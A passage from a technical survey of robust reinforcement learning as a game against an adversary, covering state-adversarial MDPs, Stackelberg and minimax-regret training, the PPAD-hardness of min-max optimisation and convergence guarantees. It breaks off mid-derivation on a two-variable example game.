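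It is less clear that the mixed equilibrium explains the improvement. The algorithm returns a single averaged set of weights, not a mixture to draw from. An agent trained with Langevin noise and no adversary did about as well as, or better than, agents trained on the robust objective without the noise. Tuning also covered 24 combinations of exploration settings for the noisy method, but only six for the other methods. Kamalaruban and colleagues claim only that sampling makes training more stable, and they leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is a better goal than a pure one.

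### False observations

In an ordinary Markov game, both players see the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where the agent does not see it. In the paper's state-adversarial MDP, the adversary can show the agent any state from a permitted set B(s) in place of the true state s. The agent chooses its action based on the state it is shown, but the next state depends on that action and the true state.

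If the agent's policy is fixed, the earlier theory still applies. A worst adversary exists, it doesn't need to randomise, and dynamic programming finds the agent's return against it. Choosing the policy is the difficult part. Zhang and colleagues prove this with an example that has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 and for each step it stays in state 2 or 3. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show the agent any state in place of the true one.

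The best policy without an adversary moves in state 1 and stays in the other two states, earning 100 from every starting state. It earns nothing when an adversary is present, because the adversary shows the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in either of the others. The table gives the worst-case returns of several policies. The row for staying with probability 0.9 is an additional calculation for the same example.

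| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 | Starting in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |

To be best from every state, a policy must earn 100 from states 2 and 3. It can only do that if it stays whenever it is shown any state the adversary can show it there, and those include all three states. But then it also stays in state 1 and earns nothing, while choosing by coin toss earns 50 from that state. So no memoryless policy, random or not, is best from every state.

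There is still a best worst-case policy among the memoryless ones if we fix where runs start. For runs that start in state 1, the best one stays with a probability of about 0.9. For runs that start in each state equally often, the best one always stays, for an average of 66.7. In an ordinary MDP, a single policy is best for all starting points, which is why dynamic programming can solve each state separately. That doesn't work here because several states may produce the same observation, and the agent has to use the same action probabilities in all of them.

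Nakanishi and colleagues state their goal for observation attacks as a Nash condition, with max-min equal to min-max. The counterexample doesn't contradict this condition, because their objective averages over starting states, but it does rule out the usual state-by-state proof. When several agents receive false observations, *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) instead uses a weaker, stage-wise equilibrium, which exists for each state taken separately if there are finitely many states.

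Memory would also help the agent in the example. If it can tell whether it earned a reward, it can stay once and, if it got nothing, move once and then stay for good. This guarantees 99 from state 1 and 100 from the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest policies that depend on the history, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) defines such policies for the same model.

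They also bound how much a memoryless policy can lose. The loss is at most a constant times the most an attack can change the policy's action probabilities, which is a reason to train policies that react smoothly to what they observe. But with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is about 19,800, while no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if an attack can change the probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

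### Disturbances that leave the best action unchanged

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that such conflicts are rare in practice. They assume that all the observations an adversary can produce from a state have the same optimal action as the state itself. An ordinary optimal policy then takes the right action under every attack and earns the same return as it would without one. No policy can earn more, even without an adversary, so the ordinary optimal policy is also an optimal robust policy from every state. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) calls the model with this assumption an intrinsic state-adversarial MDP.

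The assumption can fail near states where two actions tie or where the value of an action jumps, but they argue that such states occupy very little of the state space in complicated tasks. If values change gradually, a wrong action near a tie loses little value, although an adversary may be able to cause many such errors. Jumps are more serious. On the narrow bridge in Nakanishi and colleagues' example, an observation error as wide as the bridge can make steering left seem correct when the agent should steer right, and vice versa. Such states may be a tiny part of the state space, but an agent that takes the bridge must pass through them.

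Even if ordinary optimal policies are robust, trained agents can fail under small attacks. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. An estimate of the action values can be accurate on average and still have errors in small regions close to almost every state, and an adversary needs to reach only one of them. They therefore train a network to reduce its largest error instead of its average error. In the Atari game RoadRunner, a network trained on average error scored 43,795 without an attack and 0 with one. A network trained on an approximation of the largest error scored 49,500 without an attack and 48,230 with one.

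These results support the assumption for very small attacks. The adversary could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, about one shade of grey, and it attacked one decision at a time without planning ahead. The results also don't show that worst-case training finds the shared optimum. In their 2025 study of optimality and robustness, Li and colleagues found that this training often stops at robust policies with low natural returns.

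### The agent commits first

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, object to the Nash formulation. Designers train an agent and fix its policy before it meets the disturbances in deployment. The agent therefore moves first, as the leader does in a Stackelberg game, whereas the usual designs treat the players as moving simultaneously. Huang and colleagues also argue that a zero-sum adversary makes agents too cautious and that gradient descent-ascent makes training unstable.

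Their method changes the agent's gradient. Let θ be the agent's weights, ω the adversary's weights and ω⋆(θ) the adversary's best reply. Gradient descent-ascent follows only ∂J/∂θ, as if the adversary would stay where it is. A leader in a Stackelberg game follows the total derivative:

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dω⋆/dθ) · ∂J/∂ω.

The additional term accounts for how the adversary will respond to the agent's next change. For example, a driver who merges early may cause the car behind to slow down. Estimating dω⋆/dθ requires second derivatives of the adversary's objective, which take a lot of computation for large networks. Under suitable conditions, the updates converge if they start close enough to a local solution, where the total derivative is zero and small changes to the agent make it perform worse.

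As in the nested loop, the extra term vanishes in a zero-sum game once the adversary is fully trained. It matters only when the adversary is still learning or has an objective other than −J.

When the adversary's objective is exactly −J and the game has a saddle point, the agent's Stackelberg (max-min) policies are the same as its Nash equilibrium policies. The adversary's strategy can still differ between the two solutions. The delivery robot that takes route A a third of the time earns 2 in both wind and ice, so always sending wind is a best reply for the adversary. That pair is a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the robot would switch to route A if it knew that only wind was coming.

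When the adversary has its own objective, the Stackelberg and Nash solutions can give the agent different returns. Huang and colleagues adapt a standard result that if the adversary always has exactly one best reply, the agent's Stackelberg return is at least as high as its return in any Nash equilibrium. This holds because the agent can commit to its Nash policy, and the adversary's only best reply is then its own Nash policy. But if the adversary isn't trying to minimise J, a higher return against it doesn't mean a better worst case.

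### Over-conservatism and minimax regret

A zero-sum adversary gains most from situations that no agent can handle. Suppose that, besides wind and ice, the adversary can choose a landslide that closes both of the delivery robot's routes. Every policy then has a worst-case return of 0, so max-min ranks them all equally, and an agent that trains only against landslides learns nothing.

Huang and colleagues deal with this by rewarding the adversary for leaving the task solvable. The adversary maximises

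−αJ(θ, ω) + (1 − α)V⋆(ω),

where V⋆(ω) is the highest return that any agent could get under the same disturbance. (This α has nothing to do with the adversary's share of control over actions.) They estimate V⋆ by training another agent, the oracle, on each disturbance the adversary produces. With α = 1 the adversary is an ordinary worst-case one. With α = 0 it ignores the agent's return and looks for the easiest conditions. With α = 1/2 it maximises the agent's regret, the difference between V⋆ and J.

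In the landslide problem, the best possible return is 4 in wind, 3 in ice and 0 in a landslide. Against a robot that takes each route half the time, the adversary sends a landslide only if α is above 2/3. This robot's regret is 1.5 in wind and in ice and 0 in a landslide, and no other policy has a lower maximum regret. Minimizing maximum regret therefore gives the robot something to learn. But if landslides can't happen after all, this policy guarantees a return of only 1.5, while the max-min policy for wind and ice guarantees 2.

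Huang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that must merge onto a highway while an adversary controls how aggressively another car drives. After about 20 iterations, a zero-sum adversary had learned to block the lane, and the agent drove to the end of the ramp. With the Stackelberg update and α = 1/2, the agent learned to merge and move quickly to the far lane. It also earned a higher average reward across different levels of aggressiveness, and its results varied less.

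In a simulated lunar lander, the adversary delayed the agent's commands. Setting α to 0.4 or 0.5 worked well, while 0 gave fragile agents and 0.6 and 1 gave overly cautious ones. Choosing α automatically during training worked about as well as the best fixed values. When Huang and colleagues kept α at 1/2 and changed only the learning method, the Stackelberg update had lower variance than gradient descent-ascent.

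The highway comparison changes the objective and the update together, so we can't separate their effects. A tighter limit on the other car's aggressiveness might also have kept the task solvable against the zero-sum adversary. In both tasks, the finished agents were tested under a range of fixed conditions, but not against new attackers trained to beat each agent. The agents were clearly more useful under those conditions, but we don't know whether their worst case was better.

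Choosing the policy with the lowest maximum regret is an old criterion in decision theory, called minimax regret and usually credited to Savage (1951). In 2020, Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED, a training method that uses regret in place of the return, and Huang and colleagues describe it as the closest method to their own. PAIRED belongs to unsupervised environment design, in which a "teacher" generates training levels for a "student" agent. The student solves

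min over policies, max over levels, of [best possible return on the level − the student's return on it].

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) gives the main guarantee. Under certain conditions on the rewards, the student can solve every solvable level if it and the teacher reach a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose success always gives a reward between 8 and 10, failure always gives one between 0 and 1, and some policy succeeds on every solvable level. That policy's regret never exceeds 2, while a student that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least 7 there. A student with the lowest possible maximum regret therefore can't fail on any solvable level.

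In practice, nobody knows the best possible return on a complicated level. *TRACED* (2025) describes the substitutes that existing methods use, such as the average amount by which rewards exceed the student's value estimates. If a substitute is too low on some levels, the teacher may neglect them even though the student could learn to solve them. Huang and colleagues' oracle has the same weakness if it fails on a solvable task.

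Training also can't reduce some regret. The delivery robot has a regret of 1.5 because it doesn't know the weather. A teacher that selects cases only for the highest regret may keep choosing ones like this and pass over others on which the student could still improve.

Researchers still study regret as an alternative. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies it to agents that learn the wrong goal in training and then competently pursue that goal in new situations.

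### The best case for the Nash formulation

A defender of the equilibrium can answer that agents become too cautious because the disturbance set includes impossible tasks, not because of the equilibrium, and that a designer can change the set. Committing first doesn't fix the problem. Huang and colleagues' agents were still too cautious with α = 1, where the game keeps its Stackelberg order but the adversary is purely hostile. The agents improved because the adversary's objective changed. Minimax regret is also a zero-sum game, with regret as the payoff, so its guarantee depends on an equilibrium too.

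The order of deployment alone doesn't determine whether a Nash equilibrium is the best worst-case policy. In a game with a saddle point, an agent that can randomise loses nothing by committing first if its opponent can't see the random draws. If the opponent can see each action before it responds, the designer can model it as moving second at every step, as in an sa-rectangular robust MDP. Finite games of this kind also have equilibria.

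A Nash adversary also gives a tight upper bound on the value, which a Stackelberg adversary may not. Against the delivery robot's equilibrium adversary, no policy earns more than 2, so the value is at most 2. Route A earns 4 against the Stackelberg adversary that always sends wind, which shows only that the value is at most 4.

This defence is strongest for finite games with unrestricted randomisation and a fully observed state. For neural networks, a saddle point in the weights may not exist, and the max-min policy is the safer target. A designer can still use the gap between the two bounds to judge a trained agent, but without a saddle point the gap may stay above zero even when the agent is the best one the networks can represent. Where an equilibrium exists, the argument for aiming at it depends on an algorithm being able to get close to it in a reasonable time.

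## How hard equilibria are to compute: hardness proofs and convergence guarantees

Linear programming finds an equilibrium of a zero-sum game written as a table in a number of steps polynomial in the table's size, and Shapley's recursion extends this to Markov games with a modest number of states. When the agent and adversary are neural networks, an algorithm has to search over their weights, θ and ω respectively, and the return J(θ, ω) is in general neither concave in θ nor convex in ω. Complexity theorists call this nonconvex-nonconcave min-max optimisation, and most of their results on it are negative.

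### Global and local solutions

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that deciding whether a saddle point exists is NP-hard, even for smooth functions and approximate saddle points. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. The paper's simplest function without a saddle point is (x − y)², with x and y between 0 and 1. It has none because the minimising player does best by matching the other's number, while the maximising player does best by moving to the endpoint farther from it.

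They therefore studied a weaker goal, the local min-max solution. At such a pair of weight settings, neither player can gain more than ε by moving its own weights by at most δ. Let G be the steepest slope of the function and L the fastest rate at which the slope changes. If δ is below ε/G, every pair qualifies, and if δ is below √(2ε/L), at least one pair does. With G = L = 10 and ε = 0.01, these limits are 0.001 and about 0.045. If δ is as large as the whole range of the weights, a solution may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard again.

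The existence proof uses one step of gradient descent-ascent. If the step would leave the permitted range, it ends at the nearest permitted point instead. This rule maps a closed, bounded and convex set of weights continuously into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one pair of the players' weights unchanged. At that pair, neither player's gradient points to an improvement within the permitted range, so the pair is a stationary point. Finding an approximate stationary point is computationally equivalent to finding a local solution.

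A stationary point is a modest goal for robust training, because the agent may still have a much better policy elsewhere in weight space and the adversary may have a much stronger attack. If stationary points are hard to find, then computing an equilibrium to get a robust policy with a global guarantee is at least as hard.

### The end-of-the-line problem

A stationary point always exists, so the yes-or-no question behind NP-hardness, whether there is one, is trivial. The only difficulty is finding one. Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1994 for search problems of this kind.

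The model problem for PPAD is to find an end of a line on a map of one-way roads with 2ⁿ junctions. Each junction has at most one road in and one road out, so the roads form separate lines and loops. A short program returns the next and previous junctions for any junction we name. We know one junction where a line begins, and we have to find any other junction where a line begins or ends. There must be one, because the line that begins at our junction has to stop somewhere. But it may pass through almost all the junctions before it stops, and with n = 100 there are more than 10³⁰ of them.

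PPAD contains every problem that a fast algorithm can translate into the end-of-line problem. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm can translate the end-of-line problem into it, so that solving it quickly would also find ends of lines quickly. It is PPAD-complete if it is both in PPAD and PPAD-hard. Two well-known PPAD-complete problems are finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point and finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player table game that is not zero-sum.

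Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate local min-max solution is also PPAD-complete. Their hardness proof uses joint constraints, where the settings available to one player depend on the other's current settings.

### Why minimisation is easier

When gradient descent minimizes a single function, the function's value serves as a potential function, or measure of progress. With a step size of 1/L, each step lowers the value by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2L. If the value always lies between −B and B, the gradient's length can exceed ε on at most 4BL/ε² steps. For B = 1, L = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 400,000 steps, however many weights the network has.

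Gradient descent-ascent has no such measure, because one player raises the value and the other lowers it. In the two-route game with pure choices, the players' best replies form a loop in which the robot's return goes from 4 to 0, 3, 1 and back to 4. These returns repeat on every lap, so you can't tell from the return how many laps the players have completed.

Daskalakis and colleagues use the same contrast to explain why their hardness proof fails for minimisation. The proof hides the end of a long line inside a function, whose value at any point must be computable from nearby information alone. If both players minimise, the value must fall all along the line, so the value at a point shows how far along the line it is. If their aims are opposed, the values can repeat every few steps, and the line may close on itself.

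### Separate constraints

In robust reinforcement learning, the two players usually have separate constraints. For example, a cap on the adversary's force is the same whatever the agent's policy is. The 2020 hardness result doesn't cover this case, and later work showed how much it depends on joint constraints. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler proof for joint constraints that works even when the function is quadratic in one player's variables and linear in the other's. Problems with such functions are tractable when the constraints are separate.

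In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is also PPAD-hard with separate constraints. The players' opposed objectives had been the obstacle, because hardness proofs for ordinary Nash equilibria rely on imitation. Let F be a map whose fixed points are hard to find. One player is rewarded for choosing x close to F(y), and the other for choosing y close to x. In equilibrium, y equals x and x equals F(y), so x is a fixed point of F. But in a zero-sum game, if one player gains by staying close to the other, the other gains by moving away. Joint constraints avoid this difficulty by forbidding pairs in which x and y are far apart.

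Bernasconi and Castiglioni start from a circuit of logic gates for which finding a consistent assignment of values is PPAD-hard. One player sets a number x for each wire, and the other sets a number y. Bernasconi and Castiglioni gave up on forcing these numbers to be close, and instead let the wire carry a 1 if they are far apart and a 0 if they are close.

In the construction, the gates that read a wire also shift its two numbers by an amount that isn't known in advance. To compensate, the construction gives each wire n copies, each with a different correction, so that for some copies the correction nearly cancels the shift. This works because the shift grows only as the logarithm of n, while the corrections can cover a wider range.

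The other difficulty is that a wire that should carry a 1 may fail because its two numbers stay close together. A fixed-point argument shows that no construction of this type can exclude such failures. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore built a second PPAD-hard problem into every wire, so that a failed wire provides a solution to that problem. Every stationary point then gives a solution to one of the two hard problems. An algorithm that found stationary points in time polynomial in the number of variables and in 1/ε would therefore solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

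### Extensions of the hardness result

This result is conditional, because nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves hardness without this assumption for algorithms that learn about the function only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points. Any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the number of variables d, even if ε shrinks only polynomially with d and the algorithm can do unlimited computation between queries.

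Finding stationary points is hard even for simple functions, not only contrived ones. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is PPAD-hard for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms. The problem is easy for linear functions, so two is the lowest degree at which it could have been hard.

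The quadratic result applies directly to robust reinforcement learning. In a one-step task, the agent might set d motors and the adversary d disturbances, all between 0 and 1, with a reward that is a quadratic polynomial in these 2d numbers. If each player's weights are the numbers it outputs, J is that polynomial, and finding a stationary point of J is PPAD-hard in general.

The problem stays hard when the policy randomises each motor separately. Suppose every motor is either on or off, and the policy switches each one on independently, with its own probability. The expected reward is then a multilinear polynomial in these probabilities, meaning that no variable is multiplied by itself, and the hard polynomials include multilinear ones. Deep reinforcement learning often treats the parts of an action as independent in this way. If each player could freely correlate the parts of its own action,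 the two would be playing an ordinary table game, which has a saddle point, but with 30 motors the table would have more than a billion rows.

The difficulty depends on the number of variables. With one number per player, a grid search finds an approximate stationary point in roughly 1/ε² evaluations, which is practical at moderate accuracy. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) showed in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that high accuracy is hard even in this case. Any deterministic algorithm that uses only function values and gradients needs on the order of 1/√ε queries, so two more digits of accuracy multiply this minimum by ten. If the algorithm is given the program that computes the function, the problem is CLS-hard. CLS is a class of PPAD problems that also have a measure of progress, so CLS-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness.

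### Linked uncertainty and two learners

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that solving a robust MDP is NP-hard in general when the uncertainty is not rectangular. Even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is hard, so a nested loop may fail to solve its inner problem. Nature picks one set of parameters for the whole run, and the return depends on them through long products of probabilities, so it may have many local minima. But this hardness matters only as the number of linked parameters grows. If only the mass and the friction are unknown, a designer can try 100 values of each and simulate all 10,000 combinations.

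In a robust Markov game, two learners compete while each also prepares for the worst version of the environment. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) proved that finding an equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-hard, even when the underlying game is zero-sum and has one state and one step.

The problem is hard because the players' worst-case payoffs don't sum to zero. Suppose a table entry gives the first player r, with an error of at most e. The first player prepares for r − e and the second for −r − e, which add up to −2e. If e can vary from entry to entry, these worst-case payoffs can reproduce any two-player game. Given payoffs A and B, we subtract a constant so that A + B is never positive, which leaves the equilibria unchanged, and set r = (A − B)/2 and e = −(A + B)/2. The first player then prepares for A and the second for B, so finding an equilibrium is at least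 as hard as in a general two-player game, where it is PPAD-hard.

McMahan and colleagues also identified a large class of games that avoid this problem. If each player's loss from uncertainty is the sum of one term for its own policy and another for its opponent's, the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game with a penalty on each policy. A polynomial-time algorithm solves it when the penalties are strongly convex and easy to compute. Several common uncertainty sets have this property. The usual design with one agent and one adversary doesn't have the problem, because it involves only the agent's worst case.

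### What worst-case hardness leaves open

The hardness proofs concern the hardest functions in a class, so a particular task may be much easier. Those functions encode circuits, and nobody has shown that the return in a simulated walking task resembles them. Finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is also intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent trains large networks well.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni present their theorem as a more fundamental reason for practitioners' trouble with adversarial training. The theorem fits that experience, but training can also be unstable on easy problems. The delivery robot's game has one probability per player and we solved it by hand, yet simultaneous gradient steps circle its equilibrium without reaching it. The problem there is the algorithm, and a better one will fix it. When a deep reinforcement learning run fails to settle, we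 can't tell from that alone whether the game was hard or the algorithm was unsuitable.

The proofs show that no gradient method can find stationary points efficiently in every smooth game, because these methods get information about the function only by querying it. Any guarantee of fast convergence must therefore rely on some special property of the task.

### When the adversary's problem is easy

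One such property is that J is convex in the adversary's parameters, however complicated it is in the agent's. Researchers call this the nonconvex-concave case because, by their convention, the first player minimises. The inner problem has no bad local minima, so an algorithm can solve it efficiently and improve the agent against the solution. Bernasconi and colleagues explain that, when the players' constraints are separate, finding a local solution takes a number of queries polynomial in d and 1/ε.

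A neural adversary doesn't have this property, but a designer can obtain it by fixing a list of K disturbances and letting the adversary choose only their probabilities q₁, …, q_K. The return is then

J(θ, q) = q₁J₁(θ) + … + q_K J_K(θ),

where J_k is the return under disturbance k. It is linear in q, and therefore convex, even if the agent is a large network. For the delivery robot, the inner problem would just compare the returns in wind and ice.

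The guarantee covers only a stationary point of the worst-case return, so the agent may still get stuck with a poor policy. The designer must also list the dangerous disturbances in advance, whereas a learning adversary can search for them. Using a list seems reasonable for a robot with a dozen known failure modes. It's less attractive when the disturbance can change at every step, because the number of possible sequences quickly becomes enormous.

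### Two learning rates in tabular games

In a tabular game, each player stores separate action probabilities for every state. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) proves that two players in such a game who each follow their own policy gradient converge to the min-max equilibrium if one learns much more slowly than the other. Each player needs to see only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. The guarantee covers a finite number of samples and doesn't require the players to start near the equilibrium. The paper also states that unequal learning rates are necessary.

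Unequal learning rates approximate a nested loop because the fast player stays close to its best response, which keeps the slow player's gradient close to the gradient of its worst-case return. Using tabular policies matters because, against a fixed opponent, a tabular policy can't get stuck at a poor stationary point as long as its runs keep reaching every state. A neural network can get stuck at one because it uses the same weights for every state.

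By this reasoning, the agent should learn more slowly than the adversary. But in Tessler, Efroni and Mannor's experiment, giving the adversary extra updates made performance worse. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover their networks, but designers can't rely on the tabular result to choose good learning rates.

Even so, the method is easy to use with networks. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it among the baselines for FightLadder, a benchmark based on fighting games.

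### Looking ahead and adding entropy

Extragradient methods change the update instead of the learning rates. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients there, and then use those gradients to step from where they started. This lets each player respond to its opponent's likely next move.

Suppose the delivery robot's game starts from p = q = 1/2 with a step size of 0.1. The trial step is the same as in simultaneous training and leads to p = 0.5 and q = 0.4. Extragradient then applies the gradients from that point to the original probabilities, which gives p = 0.44 and q = 0.4. Each full step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about 0.88, so 20 steps remove more than 90% of that distance. This works because the game is linear in each player's probability. Extragradient and the closely related optimistic methods have convergence proofs for table games and similar saddle-point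 problems, but the query bound rules out an efficient guarantee for all smooth functions.

Entropy regularisation adds τ times the entropy of the agent's policy to the return and subtracts τ times the entropy of the adversary's. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions, so these terms penalise both players for predictable play. In a one-step game, the modified objective is strictly concave in the agent's probabilities and strictly convex in the adversary's, which gives it exactly one equilibrium and helps the players converge to it.

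The new equilibrium differs slightly from the old one. For the delivery robot with τ = 1, it lies at about p = 0.386 and q = 0.422. The robot's worst-case return there is 1.84 instead of 2, so its exploitability is about 0.16. With τ = 0.1, p is about 0.334 and the exploitability falls to about 0.002. A smaller τ reduces the error but also weakens the pull, so many algorithms lower τ gradually.

Cen and colleagues obtained finite-time guarantees for entropy-regularised learning in Markov games where the players know the rewards and transitions. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022) showed that gradient descent-ascent can reach the equilibrium of the original game with a suitable choice of τ during training. Both results are for tabular policies. Deep reinforcement learning often adds an entropy bonus, usually to encourage exploration, but the bonus doesn't make the return concave in a network's weights.

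### Convergence of the last policy

Many older guarantees apply only to an average or mixture of all the policies from training. The average can be close to equilibrium while the current policies keep circling it. This is a serious limitation for neural networks, because averaging the weights doesn't average the behaviour, and a designer usually deploys the network from the end of training. A last-iterate guarantee applies to the current policies.

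Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, proved the fastest such rate so far for players who start without knowing the rewards or transitions. They learn from one continuous run, and neither sees the other's actions. With high probability, the gap at every step t is at most of order

(A + B)(L + 1)^{1/4} / [(1 − γ)^{9/4} (t + 1)^{1/4}],

where A and B are the players' numbers of actions. The gap is the sum of what the two players could gain by changing alone, so it is at least as large as the agent's exploitability. L is now a bound on travel time: whatever fixed policies the players follow, the expected time to get from any state to any other must be at most L.

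Each player's best choice depends on estimates of future values, so rapid changes in those estimates shift the policies' target. Zhang's method therefore averages incoming value estimates quickly but corrects the values used by the policies only in small, capped steps, and only after every state has supplied new data. It also regularises the policies, and relaxes the regularisation more slowly when the value estimates lag behind.

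Under the same travel-time assumption, the best earlier guarantee for every step of training had an exponent of about 1/9 instead of 1/4. To reduce the bound by a factor of ten, a player now needs 10,000 times as many steps instead of about a billion times as many. The number of steps is still impractically large. With two actions per player, γ = 0.99, L = 10 and returns that range up to 100, the formula gives about 3 × 10²¹ steps to bring the gap down to 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is only an upper bound, so the actual number may be much smaller.

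The travel-time assumption is also demanding. If ice can break the delivery robot for good, the robot can't get from the broken state to any other, and no finite L exists. Restarting the simulator after each failure lets the robot leave the broken state. But the bound must hold for every pair of policies, and it fails if the adversary always knocks a walking robot over at its first step, because the robot then never reaches the later parts of the course.

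*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) extends the entropy-regularised approach to games with many players who interact in pairs and whose payoffs sum to zero overall. Its policies update in a single loop, without calling an equilibrium solver at every state and stage. The paper also notes that, because of lower bounds for a broad family of learning rules, fast last-iterate convergence depends on special structure.

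### How much data a robust equilibrium needs

Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, bounded the number of samples needed for robust Markov games in which nature replaces the normal next state with one of its own choice with probability R. For two players with A and B actions in a zero-sum game, their algorithm finds an equilibrium within ε using a number of samples of order

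H³ S (A + B) min{H, 1/R} / ε²,

where H is the number of steps in a run and S is the number of states. They also proved a lower bound with the larger of A and B in place of the sum, so for two players no algorithm can do better by more than a factor of two and logarithmic terms.

With 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions per player and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 32 million samples for R = 0.1 and 6.4 million for R = 0.5, again ignoring constants and logarithms. More disturbance requires less data here because nature overrides the ordinary transitions about once every 1/R steps. Being in a good state rather than a bad one is therefore worth at most about 1/R, so errors in the estimated transitions matter less as R grows.

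This efficient algorithm doesn't contradict the PPAD-hardness of robust Markov games. Nature's replacement reduces each player's payoff by an amount that doesn't depend on the current state or on either player's action. The two worst-case values therefore always add to a constant, and the game is still effectively zero-sum.

Jiao and Li assume a simulator that can return a sample from any state and action on request. Without one, the players may have to learn from ordinary operation. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainties*, constructed a game in which learning this way is impossible, because the worst case leads to states that ordinary operation never reaches. In that game, every algorithm's total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of runs, so its policies never become robust.

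If the worst case stays within familiar states, learning is possible, but the number of samples needed depends heavily on how the designer measures uncertainty. When the uncertainty set limits total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any event, the number of samples is polynomial in all the quantities involved, although it grows with the product of the players' numbers of actions instead of their sum. When the set limits Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of how much two distributions differ, Farhat and colleagues' bound contains a factor of exp(2H²), where H is the number of steps in a run. For 10 steps, that factor is about 7 × 10⁸⁶. No practical method could collect that much data, so the bound is not useful for longer tasks, though the true requirement may be far lower.

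Training against an adversary that can lead the agent into unfamiliar states avoids this problem, so doing this in a simulator can be worthwhile even if the two never reach an equilibrium.

### Which guarantees apply to deep reinforcement learning

The table compares the assumptions with what deep reinforcement learning does in practice.

| Setting | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Does deep reinforcement learning meet them? |
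|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley's recursion in a known game | Error shrinks by a factor of γ per round | Tabular; exact solution of every one-step game | No |
| Adversary chooses probabilities for a fixed list of disturbances | Local solution in polynomially many queries | Smooth return, convex in the adversary's parameters | Approximately, with a fixed list; not with a neural adversary |
| Policy gradient with two learning rates (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich) | Convergence to the min-max equilibrium from finitely many samples | Tabular; one player learns much more slowly | The learning rates can match, but the policies aren't tabular |
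| Entropy-regularised learning (Cen and colleagues) | Finite-time convergence of the last policies | Tabular; known rewards and transitions | No |
| Learning from a single run (Zhang) | Gap of order t^(−1/4) at every step | Tabular; bounded travel time between all states under all policies | No |
| Robust Markov game with a simulator (Jiao and Li) | Samples of order 1/ε², close to the lower bound | Tabular; samples from any state on request; nature replaces the next state with probability R | Some simulators allow such requests; the rest fails |
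| Robust Markov game without a simulator (Farhat and colleagues) | Samples of order 1/ε², with very large factors for some uncertainty sets | Tabular; worst case stays within states that ordinary operation reaches | No |
| Two neural networks with a general smooth return | No efficient guarantee; finding stationary points is PPAD-hard | Smooth return; separate limits on each player's weights | Yes, if the networks and the return are smooth |

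## Small problems solved exactly: cycling and lost stability

Problems in which each player chooses a single number show how training against an adversary can fail even without noisy gradients or neural networks. We know the equilibria of these problems and can compute every gradient exactly, so any training failure comes from how the two players learn.

### The game f(x, y) = xy

In one small game, the agent chooses x to maximise xy and the adversary chooses y to minimise it. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). The delivery robot's game has the same form, except that its equilibrium is elsewhere and its slope is six times as steep. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, derive a game of this kind from image generation, where one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. If both networks are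 linear, a common version of their objective reduces to a product of their weights.

The agent's gradient is y and the adversary's is x. With a step size of η, simultaneous gradient descent-ascent gives

x′ = x + ηy, y′ = y − ηx.

If we square both equations and add them, the terms in xy cancel:

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

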